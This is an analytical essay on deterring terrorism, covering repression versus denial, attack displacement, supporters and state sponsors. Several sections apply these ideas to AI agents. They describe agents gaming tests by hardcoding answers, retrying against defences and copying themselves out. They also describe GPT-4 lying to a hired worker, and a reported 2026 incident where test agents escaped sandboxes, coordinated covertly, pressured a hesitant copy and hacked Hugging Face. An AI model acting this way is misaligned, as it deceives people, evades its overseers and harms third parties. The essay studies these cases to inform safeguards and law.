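| Conciliatory actions a month | 4.0 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Change in next month's attacks for each extra repressive action | no clear effect | no clear effect | +2.1% |
| Change for each extra conciliatory action | rise up to about 7 actions, then fall | rise up to about 12 actions, then fall | −5.3% |

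Repression did not reduce attacks in any of the three periods. During the second intifada, ten additional repressive actions in a month were followed by about 23 per cent more attacks (nearly two) the next month. Five additional conciliatory actions were followed by about two fewer attacks. This was the period when Hamas and other religious groups, the groups people most often call undeterrable, carried out most of the attacks.

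The results for the earlier periods are less favourable to conciliation than Dugan and Chenoweth suggest. They write that larger numbers of conciliatory actions reduced attacks, which is true compared with the peak of the curve. But in the first intifada, the curve returns to its level for zero conciliatory actions only at about 15 a month. Israel averaged four, so the model predicts more attacks in a typical month of that uprising than if Israel had conceded nothing. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a few concessions may have made Palestinians doubt Israel's sincerity and encouraged armed groups to push for more.

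They also conclude that backlash is especially strong when repression falls on Palestinians in general, but their figures for the second intifada do not really support this. Each extra action against the general population was associated with 2.0 per cent more attacks, and each extra action against suspects with 2.1 per cent more. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are practically the same size.

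There are reasons to be careful with the main result too. If the army raids a town because it has learned of a planned bombing, and the bombing happens anyway, the raid will look like the cause of the bombing. The scale also counts blaming Palestinians for an attack as one repressive action, the same as a missile strike.

A more basic problem is that the study counts punishments, not threats. A threat that works need not be carried out, so it may not appear in a list of raids and arrests. Israel also took repressive action in every month of the data, so Dugan and Chenoweth can estimate what happened when it punished more, but not what would have happened if it had stopped.

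### Later studies

*Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence* (2022), a partial replication of Dugan and Chenoweth's work, found no support for their claim that conciliatory actions reduce attacks, so their most hopeful finding is doubtful.

*Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) had seemed to show that some punishment does reduce terrorism. Using data on 28 European Union countries from 2006 to 2021, it reported less terrorism where governments arrested and convicted more people for it, but no reduction from longer sentences.

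Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, then tried to reproduce the results and could not. The main measure of terrorism should have been zero wherever there were no attacks, but it took 292 different values there. It was also slightly lower where there were more attacks. The data contained zeros for many figures that the original sources had never reported. Without those figures, at most 180 of the 420 observations remained. None of the four effects was statistically significant in Fitzgerald's own estimates after a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. The European study therefore provides no evidence on whether arrests deter terrorism.

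*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) covers 177 months in Israel between 2009 and 2023. It found that more imprisonment was consistently followed by less terrorism, while killing attackers had no significant effect. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, also found no significant effect from Israel's planned killings of militants from 2000 to 2004. The 2025 study describes the effect of imprisonment as deterrence, but some or all of it may be prevention, because prisoners can't carry out attacks while they are held.

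It's unclear how far these results would hold in another country. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compared several settings and warned that findings from one may not apply to others. An earlier systematic review, *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, went through more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour.

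### How punishment can create attackers

Killing a militant can frighten his comrades, remove a skilled bomb-maker, disrupt a plan and enrage a neighbourhood. A monthly count of attacks shows only the sum of these effects. If a killing scares ten people out of attacking and moves ten others to start, the count doesn't change. Finding no overall effect is therefore weak evidence that nobody feared the punishment.

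The rule R > qG − pL shows one way punishment backfires. Suppose a young man values joining an attack at 10, after allowing for the risk of being caught, and his ordinary life at 15, so he stays at home. The army then imposes a curfew. He loses his job as a result, and the value of his ordinary life falls to 8. He now has a reason to join, although the penalty for attacking has not changed.

Anger adds to this by making an attack attractive in itself, which raises G, and by bringing in recruits and money, which improve the group's chance of success, q. Punishment is particularly likely to provoke defiance when people regard it as illegitimate, according to research on ordinary crime that Dugan and Chenoweth review. The criminologist John Braithwaite speculated that terrorists provoke harsh responses on purpose, because repression ruins any goodwill growing between a government and the people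 the terrorists claim to represent.

Even brutal punishment doesn't always provoke more attacks. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that indiscriminate Russian violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24 per cent over three months. Israel's punitive house demolitions also reduced suicide attacks for about a month. But these effects were measured over short periods, and attacks could have risen later. Karen Rasler found that repression during the Iranian revolution reduced protests at first and increased them later, a reversal that a three-month study would miss.

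### Metal detectors

The best evidence that protection reduces attacks comes from airports. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, also found that hijacking attempts fell once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more likely. By contrast, the tougher American laws of 1984 had no effect on later violence, according to a summary of the research by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland.

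Metal detectors deter partly by denial and partly by punishment, since a hijacker who is stopped at the gate fails and also goes to prison. They also prevent hijackings directly by stopping some people who try to bring a gun aboard. But a fall in attempts, rather than in successes, suggests that people decided not to try.

Those people weren't necessarily terrorists, since many hijackers in the late 1960s and early 1970s wanted a ransom or a free trip to Cuba. Dugan and Chenoweth cite the 2005 study as an example of how measures that deter common criminals may fail against terrorists.

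In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied transnational terrorism using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They tracked several kinds of attack together to see whether one rose as another fell. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer aircraft and attacked diplomats less often, but they carried out more kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which they barricaded themselves in with hostages.

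Shifting from one kind of attack to another in this way is called displacement. Enders compares terrorist groups with businesses that have limited resources. When one kind of attack takes more resources, they carry out more of another (University of Alabama, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*). Suppose a group values any successful attack at 100 and holding back at 15, and ignores punishment. It has a 40 per cent chance of hijacking an aircraft and a 30 per cent chance of seizing an embassy. If metal detectors cut its chance of hijacking to 5 per cent, the group will try to seize the embassy instead, and the expected value of its best option falls only from 40 to 30. Governments could make it hold back only by pushing its chance of success below 15 per cent at every target it might consider.

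Attacks on the new targets may harm the public more than attacks on the old ones. Sandler found that when governments fortified buildings, terrorists attacked people instead, causing more casualties in fewer incidents (NSF, the US National Science Foundation). Displacement can also reduce harm considerably, for example if a group that would have hijacked an airliner with 200 passengers kidnaps one businessman instead.

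Whether metal detectors worked therefore depends on what they were meant to do. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic from deterring it as a strategy. Metal detectors can deter a group from hijacking, but convincing the group that violence is the wrong way to pursue its cause would take much more.

### Denial against someone who accepts death

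Better protection can deter an attacker who is willing to die for a cause, because he doesn't want to die without achieving anything. It can also deter his organisation, because each failed attack uses up a volunteer, a bomb and the time and money spent on planning.

The level of protection needed depends on how much the attackers want to succeed. The table is based on the assumptions that punishment has no effect and that holding back is worth 15 to them.

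| Value of success, G | Chance of success below which the attacker holds back |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.15 per cent, or about 1 in 670 |

Guards and walls can plausibly get the chance of success below 15 per cent, and at a few important sites they might get it down to 1.5 per cent. But hardly any public place is so well protected that only one attack in 670 would succeed, and attackers would also have to believe the odds were that low to be deterred. For an actor with G at 10,000, denial can in practice stop attacks but not discourage them.

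Denial also fails if even an unsuccessful attack benefits the attacker. The historian Audrey Kurth Cronin points out that terrorist groups have aims besides winning, such as taking revenge or getting their sympathisers' attention. If a failed attack would bring a group publicity worth 20, it will attack even with no chance of success, because 20 is more than 15.

A group can also make up for poor odds by trying repeatedly. After the IRA narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it told the British government that "we only have to be lucky once". If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a group that tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Organisations that use suicide bombers can keep trying too, even though each bomber gets only one attempt.

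Denial also depends on attackers knowing how strong a defence is, which they can often learn only by testing it. Martin Libicki makes this argument about computer networks in an essay collection that Richard Marsh reviewed for Strategic Studies Quarterly. Libicki adds that hackers do most of the work before an attack, so once they are ready to strike, they have good reason to go ahead.

### Israel, Fatah and Hamas

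Some Israeli strategists think that the effects of denial can accumulate. They argue that an enemy that loses round after round will eventually stop expecting to win and will fight less or start to negotiate. *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (Kirchofer, 2017) traces the idea to the Zionist leader Ze'ev Jabotinsky, who wrote in 1923 that Arabs would make peace only when they had lost hope of breaching an "iron wall".

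The individual rounds may consist mostly of punishment, because no country can guard every orchard and bus stop. Over the years, they are supposed to build up the belief that violence won't get rid of Israel. In terms of the rule, each defeat lowers the group's estimate of q.

Kirchofer's longest example is Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization. Jordan drove the organisation out in 1970 after years of Israeli pressure, and Israel forced it out of Lebanon in 1982. In 1988 its leader, Yasser Arafat, renounced terrorism, though much more in words than in practice. Kirchofer credits this partly to Israel's campaigns, and also to American diplomatic pressure, Arafat's fear that others would replace him and the prospect of a political opening. The effect did not last, and during the second intifada Arafat founded the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, which carried out suicide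 attacks.

Hamas's attacks also declined in the late 1990s, after the Palestinian Authority, which then governed parts of the West Bank and Gaza, jailed its leaders and fighters. Prison probably accounts for a good part of the decline. The son of one of Hamas's founders recalled that its members did nothing more even after their release, which suggests deterrence. But Hamas became deadly again once the Authority released more of its members at the start of the second intifada, so its fighters had evidently not concluded that violence was hopeless.

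Kirchofer wrote in 2017 that the Gaza border was "mostly quiet", although Hamas still wanted to destroy Israel and had plenty of rockets. He thought Israel had managed Hamas's violence with considerable success for nearly three decades. Marsh, reviewing a book by Dima Adamsky, is sceptical of its similar account of Israel's turn towards missile defence and civil defence. He objects that Adamsky never shows that these defences led any enemy to call off an attack.

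On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies broke through the Gaza border fence in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and the smaller group Islamic Jihad in 2022 and 2023, and many Israeli officials took this as a sign that it was deterred. Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the attack more than a year earlier but judged that Hamas could not carry it out.

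The attack is strong evidence that repeated defeats had not taken away Hamas's hope. Its leaders had apparently learned from earlier rounds that rockets and small raids didn't work, and had spent years preparing an attack that would. This is displacement over time, from many small attacks to one very large one. It also fits Trager and Zagorcheva's idea of temporary deterrence.

Israel's fence and missile interceptors had still stopped many smaller attacks and saved lives, whether or not they deterred Hamas. Kirchofer had warned that the threat would probably return if the grievances behind it remained, so his argument allows for some failure. But an attack of this size is hard to reconcile with his advice that other countries could learn from Israel how to manage such conflicts for long periods by mostly military means.

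It also shows how misleading a count of attacks can be. Hamas and its allies killed more people that day than Palestinian groups killed in more than four years of the second intifada. A policy that halves the number of attacks could still leave people in more danger if the remaining attacks are much larger.

### AI agents that look for another way

Denial can deter an AI agent that fears nothing, but only if the agent is trying to succeed and can tell when it probably won't. For example, a coding agent that has learned to make software pass its tests by any means available may not try to edit the test files if it sees that they are locked. A cruder program might try to open the same locked file a thousand times. The lock hasn't deterred this program, but it still keeps the program from changing the file.

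The more capable agent will probably look for another way to pass the tests. It might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the real work. This is the same displacement that Enders and Sandler found, and people should expect it from any agent that searches for ways to reach a goal, malicious or not. Airport planners in 1973 could have guessed that terrorists who gave up on aircraft might turn to embassies, but a developer may not know what other routes its system could find.

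Blocking one route can be worthwhile even if it displaces attacks to another. A developer that stops an AI agent from copying itself to outside servers may find that it cheats on its tests instead, which is a nuisance but much easier to correct. Routes that lead to irreversible harm should get the strongest protection, even if the agent then does something else unwelcome.

Software can also retry far more easily than a terrorist group can. Protection that leaves a 0.15 per cent chance of success would just about deter an agent with G at 10,000 if it could try only once. If it can try 1,000 times without penalty, its chance of getting through at least once is 78 per cent. But failed attempts leave records. If people have even a 1 per cent chance of noticing each failure and shutting the agent out for good, its chance of ever getting through falls to about 13 per cent, though an agent with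 G at 10,000 would still try.

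## Deterring the supporters instead of the attacker

An attacker who would go ahead at almost any odds usually still needs people to raise money, forge passports and find the next volunteer. Most of these people don't intend to die, so a government may be able to deter them with threats that wouldn't stop the attacker.

### Terrorism as a system

After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon's research agency asked RAND what al-Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could threaten those things. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, replied that it was a mistake to treat al-Qaeda as a single actor. It had leaders, lieutenants and foot soldiers, and it relied on financiers, suppliers, recruiters, preachers, friendly heads of state, and parts of the public that provided volunteers and hiding places.

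Terrorists and their supporters differ greatly in how much they have to lose. Bin Laden may have felt he had nothing to lose, but some of his backers were wealthy men living at home, with families and reputations to protect. Trager and Zagorcheva expect supporters to be less motivated than the attackers, and so easier to deter by ordinary means.

Davis and Jenkins rejected deterrence only as the organising idea for a whole strategy, though their monograph is best known for a line in its summary calling deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. Trager and Zagorcheva quote that line as an example of the view they oppose, as does Fisher (2007) in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*. Davis and Jenkins preferred the broader idea of influence, which ranges from winning people over to crushing them. They thought it pointless to ask whether al-Qaeda could be deterred,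 and more useful to ask who might be deterred from doing what, and when.

Deterring a supporter matters less if the group can easily replace him. Suppose a plot needs five kinds of help, and each person the group asks has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing despite the threat. With only one candidate for each job, the group fills all five jobs 33 per cent of the time, but with three candidates for each, it fills them 96 per cent of the time. Trager and Zagorcheva make the same point about individuals in terrorist networks, where deterring one person achieves little unless willing replacements are scarce. A government should therefore concentrate on deterring helpers who are hard to replace, such as a banker who can move large sums or a state that can offer a safe haven.

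Davis and Jenkins found it easy to list terrorists' supporters and the threats that might deter them. Getting anyone to act on the list was harder, because many of the measures had to come from the countries where the terrorists lived or raised money. They thought Saudi Arabia in particular would have to do much more.

### Threatening people early

Major attacks take a long time to prepare, and supporters make many of their decisions while success is still doubtful. Trager and Zagorcheva think deterrence works best at these early points. Under the rule R > qG − pL, a supporter who values a successful attack at 100 (G = 100) and gets nothing from staying out (R = 0) will stay out if the expected penalty, pL, is greater than 100q. A smaller expected penalty is therefore enough to deter him early on, when the chance of success, q, is low.

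| When he decides | Chance of success, q | Expected penalty needed | Example chance of punishment, p | Actual penalty needed, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, when the plot is only an idea | 0.1 | more than 10 | 0.05 | more than 200 |
| Late, when everything is ready | 0.9 | more than 90 | 0.5 | more than 180 |

The expected penalty needed to deter an early helper can be one-ninth of what it takes to deter a late one. But early helpers are harder to catch, since a man who lends a friend some money leaves very little evidence of a bomb plot. Given the chances of punishment in the table, deterring the early helper therefore takes a slightly harsher sentence than deterring the late one.

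Laws against supporting terrorism are partly a way round this problem. In the United States it is a crime to knowingly give money, training or other material support to a listed terrorist organisation, and prosecutors don't have to connect the support to a particular attack. That raises p at the stage when a modest expected penalty is enough to deter.

Early threats have no special advantage against people who help only for pay. A forger who gets 20 in advance keeps it whether or not the attack succeeds, so the expected penalty has to exceed 20 at every stage, though that is a fairly small penalty.

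### State sponsors and nuclear terrorism

States are the easiest supporters to find, because they have territory, buildings and known leaders. The worst fear after 2001 was that a hostile government would secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, argue that this would make sense only for a leader who expected to remain anonymous. A leader who didn't care about retaliation could launch the weapon himself instead of trusting terrorists with it.

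One study used records of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008 to measure how often investigators trace attacks to the people responsible (*The Wilson Quarterly*). The overall rate was only 40 to 45 per cent (Leah, *Article Review 25*, 2013), but it rose steeply with the number of deaths. *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) gives the figure for the smallest attacks.

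| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Killed 0 to 4 people | 40% |
| Killed 100 or more | 73% |
| Killed 10 or more in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

These figures concern the terrorist group, and investigators would still have to find the state behind it. Lieber and Press think that would be easy, because a government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well, and most groups have just one or two sponsors. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, only one country that sponsored terrorism in 2013, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. North Korea has also fit that description since 2017, when the United States again designated it a state sponsor of terrorism.

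Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample, and many terrorist groups want people to know what they did. A state trying to hide its role would take more care. But when the punishment is this severe, deterrence can work with a much lower chance of discovery than 97 per cent. If a leader values a successful attack at 100 and his regime and country at 2,000, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain.

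A reader asked Press whether a sponsor might escape punishment by blaming a rogue part of its own security services, noting that the United States had done little to punish Pakistan although bin Laden had hidden there for years. Press answered with an imaginary briefing in which an Iranian official proposes this plan to the country's supreme leader, and predicted that the official would be hanged. The answer is convincing for a leader who deliberately hands over a bomb, but it doesn't cover theft, or a commander who gets hold of a weapon while his government is collapsing. Press accepts that such dangers remain.

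Writers disagree about how much proof a government should need before carrying out its threat. Davis and Jenkins wanted the United States to announce that it would act on "reasonable" evidence against any state that even tolerated terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Fisher adds that a full deterrent would also threaten states that guard their nuclear material carelessly. Lieber and Press would rather officials stop disparaging their ability to trace an attack. Their advice seems better. A lower standard of proof strengthens the threat but weakens the assurance that innocent states will be spared, and a government that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to behave well.

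### The Taliban in 2001

The Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, had sheltered bin Laden since 1996. On 20 September 2001 President Bush demanded that they hand over al-Qaeda's leaders "or they will share in their fate". A council of Afghan clerics suggested that bin Laden leave voluntarily, but the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, refused to expel him, and the Taliban government asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt. A week into the American bombing, a Taliban minister offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped. Bush refused, and by early December the Taliban had lost their last major city.

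Strictly, this was a failure of compellence, Schelling's term for a threat meant to make someone act rather than stop them from acting. Compellence is often harder because giving in is public and humiliating. The attack had already happened, so the Taliban could no longer protect themselves by preventing it. Earlier American threats had been much less frightening. After al-Qaeda bombed two embassies in 1998, the United States fired missiles at what Fisher calls "empty tents" in Afghanistan. Nobody knows whether the Taliban would have restrained al-Qaeda if they had expected an invasion. But they still refused when an invasion was plainly coming, so some hosts evidently value some things more than staying in power, or badly misjudge the danger.

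The punishment may have impressed other governments. Davis and Jenkins asked in 2002 which state would now want to copy the Taliban, but warned that the effect would fade unless the United States kept renewing it. The punishment doesn't seem to have fully deterred even the Taliban. In July 2022, less than a year after they retook Kabul, an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in the city.

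### Hosts too weak to comply

Some governments want to stop the militants on their territory but can't. The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili began their book *Triadic Coercion* (2018) after watching Israel bombard Lebanon in 2006 to make it take responsibility for Hezbollah. They wondered why anyone expected such a weak state to control such a strong armed movement.

Triadic coercion means threatening or punishing a host state to make it act against a group it shelters or supports. A study of Israel's dealings with its neighbours since 1949, summarised on the book blog The Page 99 Test (2019), found that the strategy works better against strong hosts than weak ones, because a regime needs both internal cohesion and working institutions to take on an armed group. According to an explanation on the political science site Good Authority, a clear demand and the resolve to enforce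 it aren't enough. The host must also control its territory and be secure enough to put the country's interests ahead of the regime's survival. Israel ran into this problem when it tried to make Egypt stop cross-border raids in the early 1950s. After a large Israeli raid on Gaza in 1955, Egypt's new military government sponsored guerrilla attacks on Israel.

Suppose a weak government values losing power at −100. If it moves against the militants, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 70 per cent chance of being overthrown, so moving against them is worth −70. If it does nothing, the neighbouring state will bomb it and cause a loss of 50, so it does nothing. The neighbour then increases the bombing until the loss is 90, but this wrecks the army and cuts the government's chance of winning to 5 per cent. Moving against the militants is now worth −95, so the government still does nothing.

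The larger threat failed because carrying it out also made it more dangerous for the host to comply. Helping the host pay its soldiers might do more good. That wouldn't work on a strong government that willingly sponsors militants, but threats are best suited to that kind of host.

### Relatives and communities

Fisher believes that threats could deter many supporters but that the necessary threats would be intolerable. They include threats to overthrow governments that aid terrorists, kill people who provide money or logistics, and punish attackers' families. In his view, the United States' own humanity stops it from deterring terrorists.

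One of his examples comes from the Israeli general Doron Almog. In early 2003 an Israeli agent telephoned a wealthy merchant in Gaza and told him that his son was preparing a suicide bombing. If the son went ahead, Israel would demolish the family's home and cut off the father's trade. The father talked him out of it. This success story comes from an officer of the army that made the threat, and nobody can say how many similar calls failed. But it shows how a threat to a relative can work. The merchant knew about the plan in time, had influence over his son and could expect to keep his house and business if he intervened.

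Most people in a community have none of these advantages. They don't know who is planning an attack, and couldn't stop it if they did. Threatening all of them gives the few who do have influence little extra reason to use it, and may turn the others against whoever makes the threat. Benmelech and colleagues' findings on Israeli curfews and precautionary demolitions are consistent with this. So the moral and practical objections to collective threats often coincide. Fisher seems too ready to assume that harsher threats deter better.

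The threat to the merchant may well have saved lives, but it would have ruined a man who had done nothing wrong if his son had ignored him. A government that rules out such threats will sometimes give up one that would have worked. Threatening a financier is different, because he can avoid punishment by keeping his money.

Davis and Jenkins proposed influencing a whole population by having writers and broadcasters in the Middle East explain that smallpox released in America would soon reach their own countries, where medical care was poor. Fear for their families might then lead supporters to oppose such an attack. This part of the plan used only persuasion, without threats, but they also wanted people to hear that retaliation was inevitable. The plan divided their own research team.

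### Who helps an AI

AI systems also depend on others. A developer trains the system, a deployer (the firm or person that puts it to work) gives it tasks and access to accounts, and a compute host owns the machines it runs on. To get something done in the physical world, an AI can pay or persuade people to do it. It can also get help from other AIs.

| Enabler | What it provides | What it could lose |
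|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards, the original model | Revenue, access to markets, its reputation |
| Deployer | Tasks, data, passwords | Money, customers |
| Compute host | Chips, storage, electricity | Money, customers, equipment |
| Hired or persuaded people | Physical work, identities, bank accounts | Money, liberty |
| Other AI instances | Labour, information | Depends on their goals, perhaps nothing |

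The first four rows list people and firms that the law can already threaten. None of the threats requires the AI to value anything, so this approach avoids the problem of alien values. But the people in the fourth row may not know that they are helping an AI. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model got a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

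### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, on virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and mostly from one another. The agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do this.

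OpenAI filled most of the human roles in the chain. It had trained the models, set the tasks and run the agents on systems it controlled. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other and getting disallowed internet access. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

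Other people helped without knowing it. The agents took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. They also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. A threat could at most have made these people more careful beforehand, because they never decided to help.

Other agents were by far the largest group of helpers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported that some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the rest, which they described as a "sacrifice"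 for the "collective".

Terrorist groups need recruiters partly because strangers have different loyalties. Here the helpers were agents with the same training, and they often had the same problem, a test they believed they couldn't pass honestly. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers". OpenAI suspects this came from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

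But one of the copies recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was a problem and paused. Another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A developer might be able to strengthen that hesitation, for example by training agents to report such requests to a person. Whether penalising the agents themselves would help is a separate question.

### What the law threatens

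OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face, so a law that only forbade the attack would have changed nothing. The law has to make carelessness expensive. Suppose better monitoring costs a developer 2 and reduces the chance of a serious breach from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the penalty for each breach is 20, monitoring saves the developer an average of only 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 in penalties, so the developer doesn't buy it. Any penalty above 25 makes monitoring worthwhile, if the developer expects the authorities to find out about every breach.

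The European Union has the heaviest fines of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

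Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But the AI Act exempts some research and testing, and The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. If they are right, Europe's largest fines don't apply to the activity that caused the Hugging Face incident.

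The United States has no comparable federal law. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue developers, and in some cases deployers, over defective AI systems much as they can sue the makers of other products. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company that spends billions of dollars on a model could regard as a small expense.

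Liability for harm to third parties suits the problem well, since the penalty grows with the damage and victims have a reason to sue. But it can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the owners lose the same amount however far the damage exceeds that value. Requiring insurance, or approval before the dangerous work begins, would help.

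Heavy penalties might also encourage companies to hide incidents. OpenAI published its own account and let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. If regulators learn of most incidents this way and fine companies for each one, the next developer will be tempted to disclose less. A sensible rule would punish a hidden breach much more severely than a reported one.

### Threats between states

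If a government backs the reckless project, its own courts are unlikely to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposed that states deter one another from racing for AI dominance, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, or one it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres.

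The name recalls the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens, whereas sabotage would make the project fail before it finished. The threat of sabotage is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, with some punishment in the form of wasted money. If a state goes ahead anyway and its rivals wreck the project, they have prevented the danger even though they failed to deter the state.

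Suppose a state values winning the race at 1,000, has a 50 per cent chance of winning if left alone, and loses 100 if sabotage stops it. Holding back is worth 0. If its rivals can stop the project with probability s, trying is worth 500(1 − s) − 100s. This is negative only when s is above about 83 per cent. When s is 50 per cent, trying is still worth 200, so the state goes ahead.

Reaching 83 per cent could be difficult. Satellites can easily spot a huge data centre but not a better training method, and a state might disperse its work or keep backups. Rivals also have to agree on what counts as reckless. If any large data centre might provoke an attack, a state gains little safety from restraint and may prefer to hurry or hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to address some of these problems by asking states to say in advance how they would respond, allow more transparency and build data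 centres far from cities.

Pearlman and Atzili's argument applies here too. A threat against a government is useful only if that government can control the companies on its territory. The United States and China probably can, at least when a project needs a giant, well-known data centre. A small state with a weak police force may not even know what people are running on rented servers inside its borders.

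### When threats to enablers fail

These threats don't work if the AI doesn't need the people they target. A system confined to one company's computers depends completely on that company. Once it has copied itself to machines elsewhere and can earn money to pay for them, it needs only one host that is willing or unaware. If it could eventually run its own power stations and chip factories, it would have no supporters left to threaten. Developers who publish a model's weights also make themselves replaceable, since anyone with suitable hardware can then run it.

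Supporters who don't know they are helping an attacker can still be deterred to some extent. A cloud company can't refuse a customer it doesn't know is an AI, but a fine for failing to check its customers gives it a reason to find out. Honest customers then have to identify themselves too. Such fines work better on a few large companies than on millions of people who might run an errand for a stranger online.

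Helpers that share the AI's goals are the hardest to deter. A financier who shares bin Laden's cause may also love his own house, which a government can threaten. A person who believes that an AI deserves its freedom still has a job and a family. An exact copy of the AI may have no competing attachments, and if threats don't move the original, they probably won't move the copy either. People would then have to keep the copies apart or shut them down before they could help.

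## Rogue states and leaders thought too reckless to deter

In 2002 the Bush administration doubted that it could deter rogue states. American officials had had the same doubt about China forty years earlier, and others have had similar doubts about North Korea and Iran. All three governments wanted nuclear weapons or already had them. If such doubts are mistaken, a government that attacks first because of them starts a war that deterrence might have prevented.

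### Mao's China

Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson saw China as extremist and irrational, and thought deterrence would not apply to it, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). American intelligence analysts worried more about bad judgement, warning in a 1960 estimate that China's "arrogant self-confidence, revolutionary fervor, and distorted view of the world" might lead it to miscalculate risks.

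Mao Zedong had given them some grounds for alarm. In November 1957 he told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within a century. But he was talking about a war that the other side had started. In the same speech (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, 1957) he called for fifteen years of peace so that China could overtake Britain in making steel. He admitted that China had no atomic bomb, only grenades, and that weakness gave him every reason to say that bombs didn't frighten him.

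One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show how seriously his administration considered an attack. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, from sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear strike. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, and tried again under President Johnson in 1964. The ambassador was not interested either time.

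Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, thought the danger from a nuclear-armed China was exaggerated. In a study of October 1963, he pointed out that American forces could reach China but China could not reach the United States. He judged it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless its mainland was under serious attack. In a second study, in April 1964, he argued that bombing the nuclear plants would delay China's program by four or five years at most, and that the Americans might not have found all of them.

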